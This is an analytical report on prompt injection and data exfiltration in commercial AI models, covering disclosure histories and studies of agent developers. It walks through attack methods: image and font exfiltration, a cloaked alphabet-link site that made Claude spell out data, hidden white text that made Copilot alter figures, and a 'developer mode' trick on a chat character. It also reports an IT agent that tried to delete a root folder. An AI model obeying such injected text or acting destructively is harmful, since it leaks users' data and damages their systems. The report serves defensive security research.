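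Scores can also reward the wrong thing. In a 2021 contest, teams altered phishing pages to get them past seven detectors, and among teams with perfect results, the one that had queried the detectors least won. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, had used 320 queries and finished on day 42. The third-place entrant, who worked alone, used 608 queries but finished on day 12. A criminal would probably prefer the faster method. The 42 days overstate the winners' effort, because they deliberately waited to see how their rivals were doing, but the number of queries was still a poor guide to how much effort an attack takes.

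Lack of access could have produced the same pattern of research even without career incentives. Companies rarely let outsiders see how their systems work, and a researcher who does not know the design cannot build a realistic copy. Two multinationals turned down Bieringer and colleagues' request for interviews after internal risk assessments. Apruzzese and colleagues ask companies to publish rough diagrams of their systems and to offer bug bounties with clear rules for researchers. They also report that only 51% of the papers came with public source code, and they guess that some authors feared criticism.

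Incentives and access probably both played a part, but existing studies cannot show how much each contributed. If access was the main obstacle, companies could remove much of it themselves, but if career incentives were, universities and conferences would have to start rewarding a different kind of work.

### Were practitioners right not to worry?

One security analyst told Siva Kumar and colleagues that the main threats to the analyst's organisation were targeted phishing and malware, and that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, had a more considered reason for giving it low priority. He wrote on Twitter in 2022 that many common attacks already got past detection, so "why prioritize this one?"

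Apruzzese and colleagues turned this reasoning into a method. The defender estimates what the attacker would gain and what the attack would cost them, to judge how likely the attack is. The defender then combines that likelihood with the damage to get the risk, and compares the risk with the cost of a defence. By this standard, an attack that requires a specialist and detailed knowledge of the model is unlikely when a blurred logo works just as well.

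The evidence available in 2022 mostly supported Berlin. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, held more than 1,600 reports that August. A search for "evasion" found two, and "adversarial machine learning" found six. Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained records from a commercial phishing detector, which had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain in a single month. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these pages until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. The phishers had blurred, cropped or stretched logos, or left out the company's name, using the kinds of tricks that are decades old and require no gradients.

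But the study could have missed more sophisticated attacks. The researchers admit that they could not tell from a picture how someone had made it. They also looked only at pages that the detector had classified with low confidence, and a fully successful attack would have led it to classify the page as harmless with high confidence. Few companies were looking for such attacks, and none of the 21 practitioners in Mink and colleagues' study reported monitoring models for them. Some real cases were known by then. For example, criminals had fooled a facial recognition system to impersonate customers of Ant Group, a Chinese financial company.

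The sceptics' view of gradient-based attacks still holds in at least one field. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls them impractical against systems that detect network intrusions, because outsiders can neither see the model's gradients nor query it freely. Researchers have also adapted their methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tested a detector that was in use, and considered an attacker who tries random changes instead of computing gradients.

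A company could therefore reasonably give gradient-based attacks low priority. Ignoring all attacks on models was less reasonable, since the phishers were already evading one with simple tricks. Many practitioners had also never assessed the risk. Berlin knew about the attack and judged it too expensive to be common, whereas the participant with the public interface wrongly believed it was impossible without a break-in. Neither gave the attack priority, but only Berlin was in a position to notice if it became cheap.

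Prompt injection has never required gradients or knowledge of the model's internals, and an attacker can succeed against an assistant that reads email just by guessing. At a research seminar in July 2022, two months before the attack was named, several people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess", according to a later talk by Apruzzese and colleagues. They were criticizing research that assumed attackers had too much skill.

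## The same data leak in several assistants: what happens after a researcher reports a flaw

From 2023 onwards, outside researchers attacked commercial assistants as whole products, often by trial and error, and kept finding the same flaw. Hostile text leads the assistant to show an image or open a link whose address contains the user's private data, which sends the data to the attacker's server. Researchers call this data exfiltration. Over more than three years, they reported versions of the flaw to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, so it is a good case for studying what happens when someone who understands an attack reports it to the company that owns the code.

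### How an image carries data out

A model puts a picture in an answer by writing the picture's web address in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. The application then displays the picture. In 2023, Johann Rehberger found that this could leak data from Microsoft's Bing Chat, and explained how in *Bing Chat*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red.

1. The assistant reads a web page or document that contains hostile text.
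2. Following that text, the model writes the address of an image on the attacker's server and adds private data to the end of the address.
3. The application's display code turns the address into an image.
4. The user's browser automatically asks the server for the image, and in doing so sends the whole address.
5. The attacker reads the data in the server's log.

The user does not have to click anything and may not notice the image. Roman Samoilenko's version of the attack on ChatGPT, published in April 2023, used a single-pixel image (Willison, 2023). A link can carry data in the same way, though usually someone has to click it. An assistant with a tool for opening web pages can make the request itself.

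The prompt injection succeeds at step 2, where no complete defence exists. Steps 3 and 4 are ordinary display and network code, which an engineer can change so that the browser loads images only from approved servers. The browser then doesn't send the data in any other image's address, whatever the model writes. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Rehberger argues that outside communication is the only part of Willison's "lethal trifecta" that Microsoft could realistically restrict in its Copilot assistant, which is designed to read private data and strangers' messages.

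### ChatGPT and Bard in 2023

ChatGPT would load an image from any server. According to SecurityWeek, Rehberger discovered the leak independently of Samoilenko. He reported it to OpenAI on 9 April 2023, and OpenAI classified the report as "won't fix". In September he sent the company a draft of Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT* and received only an automated reply. Meanwhile OpenAI was adding plugins, web browsing and custom chatbots, and Rehberger thought each new feature increased the risk.

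OpenAI introduced a partial defence that December, and Rehberger tested it for Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*. Before showing an image, the ChatGPT website checked with an OpenAI service whether the image's address was safe. Rehberger tried a separate address for each letter and digit, and nine of the 36 passed. With these he could send out the word "hi" one letter at a time. The iPhone app had no such check, because OpenAI had built the check into the website and would have to add it to each app separately.

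Google's Bard already had a control that ChatGPT lacked, a content security policy, which tells the browser which servers a page may load content from. The policy blocked images from unknown addresses, but it allowed any address ending in google.com, and Google's Apps Script service lets anyone run a small program at such an address. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard*, Rehberger describes using one of these programs to collect a user's conversation, after working on the idea with Joseph Thacker and Kai Greshake. He put the hostile text in a Google Doc, which an attacker can share with people who haven't asked for it. He reported the flaw on 19 September 2023, soon after Google had connected Bard to users' email and documents. When he asked about progress a month later, Google said it had fixed the problem.

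Someone at Google had evidently considered that images could leak data, but the company's control mistakenly allowed every address on its own domain. OpenAI had no such control, and after learning of the leak, it chose to leave it open for most of a year.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot, in two versions

Rehberger credits Microsoft with being the first company to acknowledge and fix the image leak, in Bing Chat in 2023. In January 2025 the security startup Aim Security found a related leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams, and named it EchoLeak. An attacker only had to send the user an email. Goldman (2025) reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Copilot could read the email in the background, search the user's files and send out what it found.

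Microsoft already had a classifier that looked for injected instructions and code that removed links from Copilot's answers, but Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the attack got past both. Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. The repair took five months, which Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, considered very long. He told Goldman that one reason was the time it took to find the right teams at Microsoft and teach them about the flaw and its remedies. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected.

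Gruss's company sells protection for AI agents, so it benefits if EchoLeak looks new and frightening. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack that researchers had already seen in a dozen products. But Gruss's explanation of the delay is specific and plausible. If he is right, the people responsible for one Microsoft assistant still had to learn about this kind of leak two years after Microsoft had dealt with it in another.

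That autumn Rehberger noticed that Copilot could now preview a web page inside the chat. The preview removed ordinary images, but web pages can also load background pictures and fonts from other servers. He asked Copilot to write a page that tried as many ways of loading an outside file as possible, and one of them worked. The content security policy differed between the products that contained Copilot and was often too permissive. Its rules for fonts were looser than those for images, so he used a font to send out the contents of an email from Word and Excel. Microsoft paid him a bounty in December 2025 and finished the fix in March 2026.

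### Claude and the alphabet of links

When Anthropic released its web-fetching tool to developers in September 2025, it warned against using the tool where Claude handles untrusted input alongside sensitive data (quoted in Willison, 2025). In the Claude chat application, where the tool works alongside a memory of the user's past conversations, Anthropic limited which addresses Claude could open. In *The Memory Heist*, Paul (2026) found by testing that Claude could open an address only if the user had typed it, a search had returned it, or a page Claude had already fetched linked to it.

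These rules stopped Claude from adding a user's name to the end of a web address. So Paul built a website whose first page linked to a page for each letter of the alphabet. Each of those pages linked to another set, and so on. Claude could spell out a name by following links that the rules allowed, while the server recorded its path. To persuade Claude to do this, Paul disguised the site as a coffee shop's, with a security check that required AI assistants to identify their users. Willison (2026) noted that the site showed the check only to Claude, so a human visitor would have seen nothing odd.

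The idea of leaking data one character at a time was already public. Rehberger used it on ChatGPT in 2023. Zvika Babo of the security company Radware did so again in 2025, after OpenAI had stopped the model from adding data to web addresses. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* reports that Babo supplied ready-made addresses, one per character. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* dates Radware's report to 8 January 2026, six months before Paul published his.

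Anthropic said it had already found the flaw, so it may well have known about the technique but not yet changed the product. By 15 July, six days after Paul's article, it had fixed the flaw by stopping Claude from following links on the pages it fetched.

### A Word document with no outlet to close

The last case has no such simple repair. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, described it in *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), on his blog En Klype Salt. An attacker hides instructions in a Word document in white eight-point text. As The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* explains, Word removes the colour and size before passing the text to the model, so the model receives no sign that the words were hidden.

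When a user drafts a report from that document, Copilot may alter the figures and copy the hidden instructions into the new file. In Måløy's demonstration, it halved the numbers in a financial report. The new file can then infect other files, even if the original is gone.

Microsoft tried twice to stop the attack. In April 2026 it released a new editing feature that blocked Måløy's original wording, but on the day he confirmed this, he got a different version to work. In July it upgraded the model to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and a day later his attack succeeded against the newer GPT-5.6. Måløy had originally given Microsoft 90 days before he published. After 144 days he described the method because he reasoned that organisations could not protect themselves from a risk they had never heard of, but he withheld his exact wording.

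This attack can do harm without sending anything off the user's computer. Copilot reads one document and writes another, as the user asked, so a list of approved servers would not catch a wrong number in the result. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, Måløy doubts that a filter would solve the problem either, arguing that anything able to recognise the attack would need to be roughly as capable as the model it protects. Ordinary code could detect white text and warn the user, but an attacker might then put the instructions in plain view in a long appendix.

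The dates for all these cases show how much the responses varied.

| Product and flaw | Reported | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, images | 9 April 2023 | Partly, in December 2023, after eight months |
| Bard, images | 19 September 2023 | By 19 October 2023, within 30 days |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, EchoLeak | January 2025 | By June 2025, after five months |
| ChatGPT, ready-made addresses | September 2025 | Mid-December 2025, after about three months |
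| Microsoft 365 Copilot, page preview | 16 October 2025 | 5 March 2026, after 140 days |
| Claude, chains of links | By 9 July 2026 | By 15 July 2026 |
| Copilot for Word, self-copying instructions | 6 March 2026 | No complete repair by 28 July 2026, after 144 days |

### What an outsider can see and change

In late 2023 Willison told RedMonk that when he found a prompt injection flaw in someone's application, he could not tell them what to change. In the web security he was used to, someone finds a flaw, works out the fix and tells everyone. If an engineer later makes the same mistake, a researcher can point it out and explain how to fix it.

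That is true of the injection, but less so of the leak. In the same interview, Willison said the image leak should be quite easy to plug by refusing to load images from other servers. A researcher who reports a leak can therefore often recommend a sound way to close the channel through which data escapes, even if the injection has no complete fix. Måløy had no such channel to point to, so he could offer Microsoft much less.

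Researchers also have trouble finding out what a company did with their advice. After Google said it had fixed Bard, Rehberger saw that the content security policy was unchanged and that images still appeared. He guessed that Google had added a filter. He found that ChatGPT's check accepted an address ending in one letter but rejected an almost identical one ending in another, and he could not tell why. He hoped OpenAI was not relying on a language model alone to decide.

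Finding flaws from outside is slow as well. Aim spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot, and Måløy had to repeat his attack after each change to see whether it still worked. Hidden defences also make it harder for engineers elsewhere to learn from a repair. Anyone can read a website's content security policy in a browser and copy the idea, but OpenAI's check ran on its own servers. Rehberger asked the company to publish the details.

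Companies usually receive these reports through a disclosure programme, sometimes run by an outside platform such as Bugcrowd, and may pay a bounty for a flaw they did not know about. The researcher first has to get someone to agree that the report describes a security problem. Google agreed in 22 minutes when Rehberger reported an image leak in a tool for developers, according to Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI*.

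Other reports went less smoothly. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger showed that hostile text could make Claude send a user's data out through Anthropic's own file-upload service. In October 2025 Anthropic's programme closed his report within an hour as out of scope, but the company later said such leaks were in scope. The security firm PromptArmor followed up four times on an image leak in OpenAI's developer platform, but the report was still closed as "Not applicable".

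A disclosure programme can therefore get knowledge to the right engineers, but only if the first person to read the report recognises the problem. Someone who classifies every odd answer as model behaviour may miss that the application has sent a user's data to a stranger. Bounties give researchers a reason to keep trying, though an unpaid report can be as useful to the company as a paid one.

### What the product teams have to weigh

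In the forum post *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery?*, an engineer named Saif wrote that his security team had sent him an article about how a hostile web page could take control of another ChatGPT plugin. He asked what OpenAI was doing about it and what plugin developers could do in the meantime. He knew that Zapier, a company that connects web services, made users approve each request on its website, but he thought this made the product worse and wanted a middle ground. One reply suggested that he look at OpenAI's careers page. Saif knew about the attack and was willing to act, but neither the article nor the forum had given him a fix he wanted to use.

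The features that leak data are also useful. People want pictures in answers and an assistant that can follow links from one page to the next. Willison (2023) called OpenAI's safety check "a bit weird" and pointed out that OpenAI could have blocked all outside images. That would also have stopped ChatGPT from showing harmless ones. Anthropic's repair was more thorough but sacrificed more functionality, because Claude lost the ability to follow links on a page it had fetched, which it had been using for ordinary browsing.

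Even a good fix may depend on the customer's settings. Måløy had also found that emails from outside an organisation could manipulate Copilot in Outlook, for instance into changing meeting times in a daily summary. Microsoft fixed this, but the fix works only if the organisation has turned on a setting that marks outside senders.

Companies and researchers also disagree about severity. Google told one researcher that an image leak in Antigravity, its coding tool, was intended behaviour, according to a message that Willison quoted. Doubts about the severity of prompt injection were reasonable early on, but became harder to defend once assistants could read email and company files, because a successful attack could then expose much more than one conversation. In 2023, Willison told RedMonk that as far as he knew nobody had yet lost money to prompt injection, and a product manager had to weigh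 a hypothetical theft against a feature that users could see.

### Why the leak keeps coming back

By 2026, Willison had tagged 45 posts on his blog as being about data exfiltration. Leaks may have kept recurring because product teams never heard about the earlier cases, or because they had heard but nobody had checked the particular ways data could leave each product.

There is some evidence that knowledge failed to spread, even within companies. Gruss's account of Microsoft is the most direct. Embrace The Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps* reports that Google's NotebookLM, a tool for analysing documents, was vulnerable to data exfiltration in 2024, after Google had repaired Bard. Google and OpenAI have both published ways to limit leaks through web addresses. One is to let the assistant open an unfamiliar address by itself only if a search engine has already indexed it. Rehberger recommended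 this method, although small amounts of data can still get out. He did not think Copilot had adopted it by spring 2026.

But in most of the later cases, the product's maker had already put a control in place. Bard restricted images, Copilot's preview removed them, and Claude checked every address. In each product, the attacker found a route that the control did not cover. Claude's iPhone app needed a separate fix in December 2024, according to a message from the finder that Willison (2024) reposted. In August 2025, Willison noted in *The Summer of Johann* that the coding tool Cursor could leak data through diagrams. Check Point Research later got data out of ChatGPT through the environment where it runs code.

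Separate outlets therefore explain more of the recent cases than plain ignorance does. But finding an outlet also takes knowledge, and an engineer who adds page previews or diagrams to an assistant may know what prompt injection is without realising that a font or a diagram can send data to another server. This is harder to teach than a warning about images, because it applies to features that nobody has built yet.

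Published reports also make failures look more common than they are, because researchers seldom write about a product they could not break. WithSecure's *When your AI Assistant has an evil twin* is a partial exception. The researchers tried to get data out of Gemini, Bard's successor, and found that Google had blocked the automatic routes they tried, including images. Their remaining attack worked only if the user believed a false message from Gemini and acted on it.

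Engineers can need less of this knowledge if every feature has to use the same control. Rehberger suggested in 2023 that OpenAI check addresses on its servers, which would protect both the website and the phone apps. A shared component for displaying model output could do the same for previews, diagrams and fonts, much as Google's special text type did for database queries.

Engineers who build on another company's model have less control. PromptArmor reported a leak in the pages where developers read their application's logs on OpenAI's platform. Data could leak even if the developers had blocked images in their own application, because OpenAI's log viewer still loaded them.

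Embedding a ready-made assistant in a website creates a similar problem. Its supplier may rely on the website's content security policy to block leaks, as Copilot partly did. Rehberger wants suppliers to state clearly which protections their assistant provides and which the host must add. Without that information, an engineer who moves the assistant from one site to another could unknowingly remove its main protection.

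## What developers of AI agents know and do: two interview studies from 2026

An outside researcher can see which leak a company repaired, but not what its engineers knew when they wrote the code. In two studies from June 2026, researchers interviewed developers of AI agents to find out what they knew. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, spoke to 28 people in China who build agents alone or in small teams. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, spoke to 35 developers at IBM.

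Lee and colleagues built their interviews on an existing framework for explaining why people do or do not follow good security practice. It names three possible barriers, which look like this for an engineer building the email assistant:

- **Awareness.** The engineer does not know that an incoming email can redirect the assistant.
- **Motivation.** The engineer knows, but has a launch date to meet, and no customer has asked for protection.
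- **Ability, or means.** The engineer wants to protect users but has no control that works well enough, or no way to tell whether it works.

Warning engineers about prompt injection helps only if they are unaware of it. If a deadline keeps them from addressing it, they need a manager who will extend the deadline, and if they have no working control, they need someone to build one.

### Twenty-eight independent developers in China

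Zhang and colleagues recruited participants mainly through posts on the Chinese social networks Rednote and WeChat. Of the 80 people who responded, 28 had built at least one agent independently, and all 28 took part. Only one had a background in security or privacy. The others included students, teachers, engineers and a news worker. Participants had built agents for purposes such as teaching children, answering health questions and offering emotional support. Thirteen had written their own code around a model, while eight had used platforms such as Coze and Dify, which let people assemble an agent with little or no programming.

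The interviewers began with open questions, such as what privacy or security issues the developer's agent might involve. They named and briefly explained prompt injection only later, so they could first see which issues developers thought of without help.

One of the 28 participants brought up prompt injection without being asked about it. He compared it to traditional attacks on databases, a comparison David C considers dangerous. Eight participants recognised that someone could attack an agent with crafted prompts, for example to extract its private documents or its system prompt. One of them had seen this happen to a "digital human", an animated character that responded to viewers' comments. A viewer typed "developer mode" followed by a command, told the character that it was a cat and asked it to meow 100 times, and it began meowing. This was harmless because the character could do little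 except talk, but someone could use the same trick to ask an agent with access to customer accounts for something worse.

The figure of one in 28 measures only what people thought of first. Sixteen participants mentioned risks of the kinds listed in Google's Secure AI Framework, which includes prompt injection, but Zhang and colleagues do not say how many did so before the interviewer brought them up. One participant had learned in company training how to counter prompt injection. Eleven were unaware of risks such as model evasion and reverse engineering even when asked about them directly, though a developer can build a safe email assistant without having heard of either.

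### Why hallucination looked like the security problem

The risks participants described were often harmful content or hallucination, in which a model states something false. One worried that a teaching agent would give wrong answers. Another feared that a child who had been reading educational books might ask how to make a bomb and get a reply. These faults are serious, but they can occur without an attacker, and an agent that avoids both could still send a user's data to a stranger.

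Zhang and colleagues trace the confusion to how the developers saw their work. Sixteen considered themselves their users' peers and treated development as exploration or a passion rather than formal production. They judged risks by whether users would notice and mind them. One left a camera out of a product because many users would have refused to adopt it. Several learned about problems from users, in chat groups or in interviews before they started building.

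Users' complaints work well for finding wrong answers but not for finding prompt injection. In the image leaks that researchers found in commercial assistants, the victim might see nothing unusual. A developer who relies on complaints could therefore run a leaking agent for months and believe it was safe.

Hallucination and prompt injection can also look the same to a developer, because in both cases the agent does something nobody intended. One participant had put database credentials in a local file and worried that an agent unable to finish its task would search for them. He understood that an agent may use anything it can access, though he did not mention an attacker.

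Some precautions that developers took against unreliable models would also limit an attack. Ten developers built fixed workflows, in which the steps are set in advance, because they did not trust the model to choose its own. It is much harder to add a step to such a workflow through hostile text. Others avoided collecting sensitive data, which leaves less to steal. The machine-learning practitioners interviewed a few years earlier had likewise adopted protective habits for the sake of accuracy.

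This kind of protection may not last, however. A developer who chose a fixed workflow because the model made mistakes has a good reason to loosen it when a more reliable model comes out. A developer who wanted to contain attackers would first want to know whether the new model also resists attacks.

### Time, trust and home-made safeguards

The independent developers faced other barriers besides lack of awareness. Most accepted at first that security was their job, since they worked alone. But nine put it off until their product grew or faced a concrete threat, and ten shifted responsibility to platforms, model companies or users. One thought that companies like OpenAI "have more responsibilities because their companies are bigger". Nine said they were short of time, money or computing power.

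Thirteen developers built their own safeguards by writing encryption code, building modules to remove personal details, or training a model further to behave as they wanted. Participants largely attributed this to a lack of security education, which had left them unaware of existing specialised tools, and said the platforms they used offered little help. Home-made encryption is a bad sign because the programmers tested by Acar and colleagues often wrote insecure substitutes without realising it. Thirteen developers also admitted to sending users' data to outside services or storing it unencrypted.

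Twenty-one developers rarely looked at formal documentation before adding an outside service to their product. One explained that "whether or not I see the document, I still need to use the service". The documents were mainly privacy policies, so this does not show that developers also ignore technical security guidance. Six added no server-side controls of their own because they assumed that a reputable service was secure by default, much as earlier practitioners had trusted popular machine-learning libraries.

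Nobody else was likely to catch problems that the developers missed. Eleven developers said their products received little or no legal or regulatory scrutiny, largely because they distributed them in chat groups rather than through app stores.

These findings come from what participants said about themselves in interviews that averaged 40 minutes. The participants volunteered, so they may have been more engaged, and perhaps better informed, than other independent developers. They all came from China, and Zhang and colleagues think that Chinese law and a culture of personal trust between developers and users influenced some of the answers. The counts show that a pattern exists but not how common it is, so we can't conclude from them that one in 28 independent developers knows about prompt injection.

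### Thirty-five developers at IBM

Lee and colleagues recruited only people who had already worked on risks in an agent with real users, so they were unlikely to find widespread ignorance of those risks. Each participant came from a different product team. The participants' agents handled customer support, IT maintenance, banking queries and similar work.

Before the interview, each developer filled in a questionnaire. They picked the three principles that concerned them most for their product from a list of eight, such as "Reliability and Safety", and rated how relevant various risks under those principles were. The risks came from a catalogue called the AI Risk Atlas. Depending on the principles they picked, developers read descriptions of injection attacks, unauthorised use and attacks on connected tools before their interviews.

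One of the interview's two exercises was a ranking task. The researchers randomly chose five risks that the developer had rated as relevant and put them on an online whiteboard. The developer arranged them in order of importance for the product, then explained why one was at the top and another at the bottom. The researchers were mainly interested in the explanations.

For the other exercise, the developer drew a cause-and-consequence diagram, known as a bow-tie because of its shape:

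1. The developer picks a risk that the team has tried to reduce and writes it in the centre. For the email assistant, this could be a leak of private messages.
2. On the left go the causes, such as a hostile email or a mailbox search that returns too much.
3. Next to each cause, the developer adds preventive controls, which are meant to stop it from leading to the leak. Removing the assistant's ability to write to strangers is one.
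4. On the right go the consequences, such as a competitor reading a contract.
5. Next to each consequence, the developer adds protective controls, which are meant to reduce the harm. A log could show whose messages had left, so that the company could warn them.

For each control, the interviewer asked what had been difficult and what the team had given up. The diagram therefore recorded what developers had built as well as what they feared.

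Lee and colleagues grouped the developers' concerns into ten risks.

| Risk | Developers who raised it, of 35 |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate output | 19 |
| Actions that nobody can explain or trace | 16 |
| Leaks of personal or proprietary information | 14 |
| Attacks on, or damage to, connected tools and data | 10 |
| The agent breaking the rules set for it | 8 |
| Behaviour that is hard to reproduce | 8 |
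| Unclear responsibility for what the agent does | 8 |
| Errors that build up from step to step | 7 |
| Delays that build up from step to step | 4 |
| Unauthorised use of the agent | 3 |

Inaccuracy was the top concern here too, but this time because an agent that works through many steps can carry an early mistake into everything that follows. Not all of the ten developers who worried about connected resources were thinking of attackers, since an agent can also do damage on its own. A cybersecurity team had caught one developer's IT agent "trying to find and delete root folder".

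The developers typically wrote an agent's rules into its prompt, including which users could see what. No code enforces such rules, and several developers understood this central weakness well. Eight worried that the agent would break the rules, and one said that such constraints "are not really constraints". Another, whose agent handled bank transactions, wanted to protect "every step" from prompt injection.

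### How business success set the priorities

The developers ranked risks largely by how each one could affect the product. Fourteen considered how a risk would affect the quality of the agent's work, and 13 whether it would put users off. Twelve thought about how bad a failure would be once the agent was in use, 11 about breaking regulations, and nine about what clients or the business currently wanted.

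Security risks can rank high under this system when a customer cares about them. One developer ranked exposing personal data to outside tools high because "clients are always concerned" about it. Another ranked the exploitation of users' trust in the agent low, describing it as "much longer along the road map, not right now". Neither developer based the ranking on how likely an attack was or how easily it would succeed.

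Developers sometimes ranked a risk higher because it was hard to fix. One ranked leaks of proprietary data high because an agent could leak in many ways and the remedy "is not fully understood yet". By that reasoning, prompt injection should rank near the top, since it has no complete fix.

A high ranking did not guarantee that developers would do the work. Twenty-two developers said controls added engineering work, which continued after launch as new attacks appeared. Twelve said controls made the agent perform worse, ten that they competed with other business priorities, and nine that there was too little time. Products and models could change faster than a team could evaluate a new safeguard.

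Fifteen developers described risks that they did not fully control, because another team had built the component or because they saw the risks as someone else's job. One, who left regulatory concerns to the organisation, said, "I'm the tech guy." Another depended on a tool with a vulnerability in its code, but the team that owned the tool did not prioritise the repair, so the developer's team had to work around it. Lee and colleagues count this lack of full control as a barrier to motivation. But the second developer knew about the flaw and wanted it fixed, and lacked only the authority to fix it.

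### Controls that make an agent less of an agent

Companies value agents that can choose their own steps, use many tools and cope with unexpected requests. Most of the controls developers described reduce this flexibility. Fifteen developers had given their agents predetermined actions or restricted the agents' responses. Eight had limited which tools an agent could use or how it could use them, seven required a person to approve or revise its actions, and five had given it easier tasks.

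One developer's team had replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own database queries, to handle a wider range of questions. The results became harder to repeat. The developer now described the agent as a "predefined workflow", which was more predictable but lost some of the flexibility the team had wanted from an agent.

Controls on tools raise the same difficulty. A developer whose team had given its agent only very specific tools said, "The more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is." Another kept an agent from using a confidential sales database together with Google Search, in case the data ended up in a search. This is sound practice, and it breaks up Willison's "lethal trifecta" by separating private data from a means of sending it out. But a salesperson preparing for a meeting may well want the customer's order history and the latest news about the company in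 one answer.

Nine developers used access control of this sort, for example by limiting the agent to data that its user was allowed to see. Eleven filtered what went into or came out of the agent, and 14 checked its work, sometimes with a second model. Seventeen worried that controls were inconsistent, and a major reason was that many of the controls ran on language models. One developer said that adding such a control meant "introducing another point of failure". A model that checks another model for signs of an attack also reads the attacker's text, so that text could mislead it too.

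### Not knowing whether a control works

Thirteen developers said agents were too new for mature controls to exist. One called steering an agent's behaviour "a very open area of research" and said developers "desperately need" better methods. Another had resorted to a disclaimer and described it as "a crappy solution".

Ten had trouble measuring the risk, so they could not tell which controls they needed or whether the ones they had were sufficient. There was almost no way to confirm that a legal and compliance agent's answers were correct. Another agent did such specialised work that general tests were useless, and the team could not get enough examples from its client to write its own tests. Even developers who had a suitable test doubted that it would predict what happened in a live system.

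Failure rates are even harder to measure for prompt injection. A team can estimate how often an agent misreads an invoice by testing it on a thousand invoices, but testing it on a thousand known attacks won't establish how often an attacker will succeed, because a real attacker will write a new one when those fail. A proper measurement requires an adaptive attack, in which the tester knows the defence and keeps changing the attack, and few product teams have anyone who can do this.

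The IBM study also has limits. IBM had an AI ethics board and company-wide tools for AI governance, which many employers lack. The developers were talking to researchers at their own company, so they might have been reluctant to describe carelessness. The three people who sorted the answers into themes were IBM employees at the time, although they discussed the themes with colleagues from outside IBM. Like the Chinese study, the IBM study relies on people's own accounts.

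### Setting the two studies side by side

The two studies' counts don't show that company developers know far more. Ten developers at IBM raised attacks on connected resources and one Chinese developer raised prompt injection, but many of the IBM developers had read a list of risks beforehand, while the Chinese developers started without one. The IBM category also includes accidents. The reasons people gave are easier to compare.

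| Barrier | Independent developers (28) | IBM developers (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | One raised prompt injection unprompted; 8 recognised attacks through crafted prompts | All had worked on agent risks; 9 said they had little established guidance for identifying them |
| Motivation | 9 postponed security; 10 shifted responsibility to others | 10 cited other business priorities; 15 described limited ownership of some risks |
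| Means | 13 made safeguards by hand; 9 lacked time, money or computing power | 13 lacked mature controls; 10 lacked ways to assess risk |

The two groups differed most clearly in awareness. Many of the independent developers did not know that someone might deliberately write text to take over their agent. The IBM developers knew this, or had at least read about it, and could describe what they had tried. They mainly lacked controls they could trust and ways to test them.

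The two groups had similar motivations, although they worked in very different conditions. Both put features first and expected somebody larger or more specialised to handle part of the problem. The independent developers looked to the platforms, while those at IBM looked to other teams or to the organisation. If awareness alone determined what developers did, these attitudes should have been much less common in the better-informed group.

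### What the code and the products show

Developers can misremember what they built or describe it generously, so the code itself is a useful check. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined 157 open-source agent projects. Each had at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers looked for tests, small programs that check whether the software behaves as intended.

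Many of the projects (137) had ordinary tests, and 95 had tests related to security or safety, but only eight had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. In 45 projects, the researchers traced a path by which untrusted content could influence a sensitive action, and 97.8% of these projects had no matching test.

Controls were much more common than tests of attacks. Of the 148 projects in which a model could run commands on the computer, 137 had some form of approval or authorisation, a broad category that includes ordinary login checks, and 103 isolated the commands from the rest of the machine. Dai and colleagues warn that a project may guard one route to an action and leave another open, so that a command that needs approval in the chat window runs without it in an automatic mode. OpenAI's image check for ChatGPT once had a similar gap.

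A product with no test for prompt injection may still be safe. The browser-use project, which lets a model operate a web browser, tests two deterministic safeguards that stop the agent from opening prohibited sites and from receiving the contents of password fields. But the researchers found no test of whether a hostile page could make the agent misuse the sites it is allowed to visit.

The study cannot show why the tests are missing. The code would have the same gap whether its developer had never heard of prompt injection or just didn't know how to test for it. The counts show only that a control or test exists, not that it works. The researchers also could not see defences that a model company supplied or that someone added when installing the software. They used a language model to help find relevant files, then checked the results by hand.

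Attacking a product tests more directly whether its controls work. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial agent products in 2025 and report the results in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*. The researchers all worked at IBM and do not name the products. One was an assistant that finds and repairs software bugs, and the other was a platform where customers design their own agents. In both, the testers ran their own code on the computers that hosted the agents. They then asked the development teams what had been protecting the products.

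One answer from the bug-fixing team was that a user who asked the assistant to look at a bug report was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But an attacker could hide text in the report that the agent would read and the user would not see. The team had also based its list of permitted commands on those the agent often needed in benchmark tests, without realising how much some of them could do. It had relied, too, on cloud systems that had safely hosted ordinary applications, but their monitoring did not flag the attack because the agent's actions came from a trusted service inside the network.

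The platform imposed few restrictions because its developers assumed that customers would add safeguards before deploying an agent. If those customers resembled Zhang and colleagues' participants, some of them assumed that the platform would provide the safeguards.

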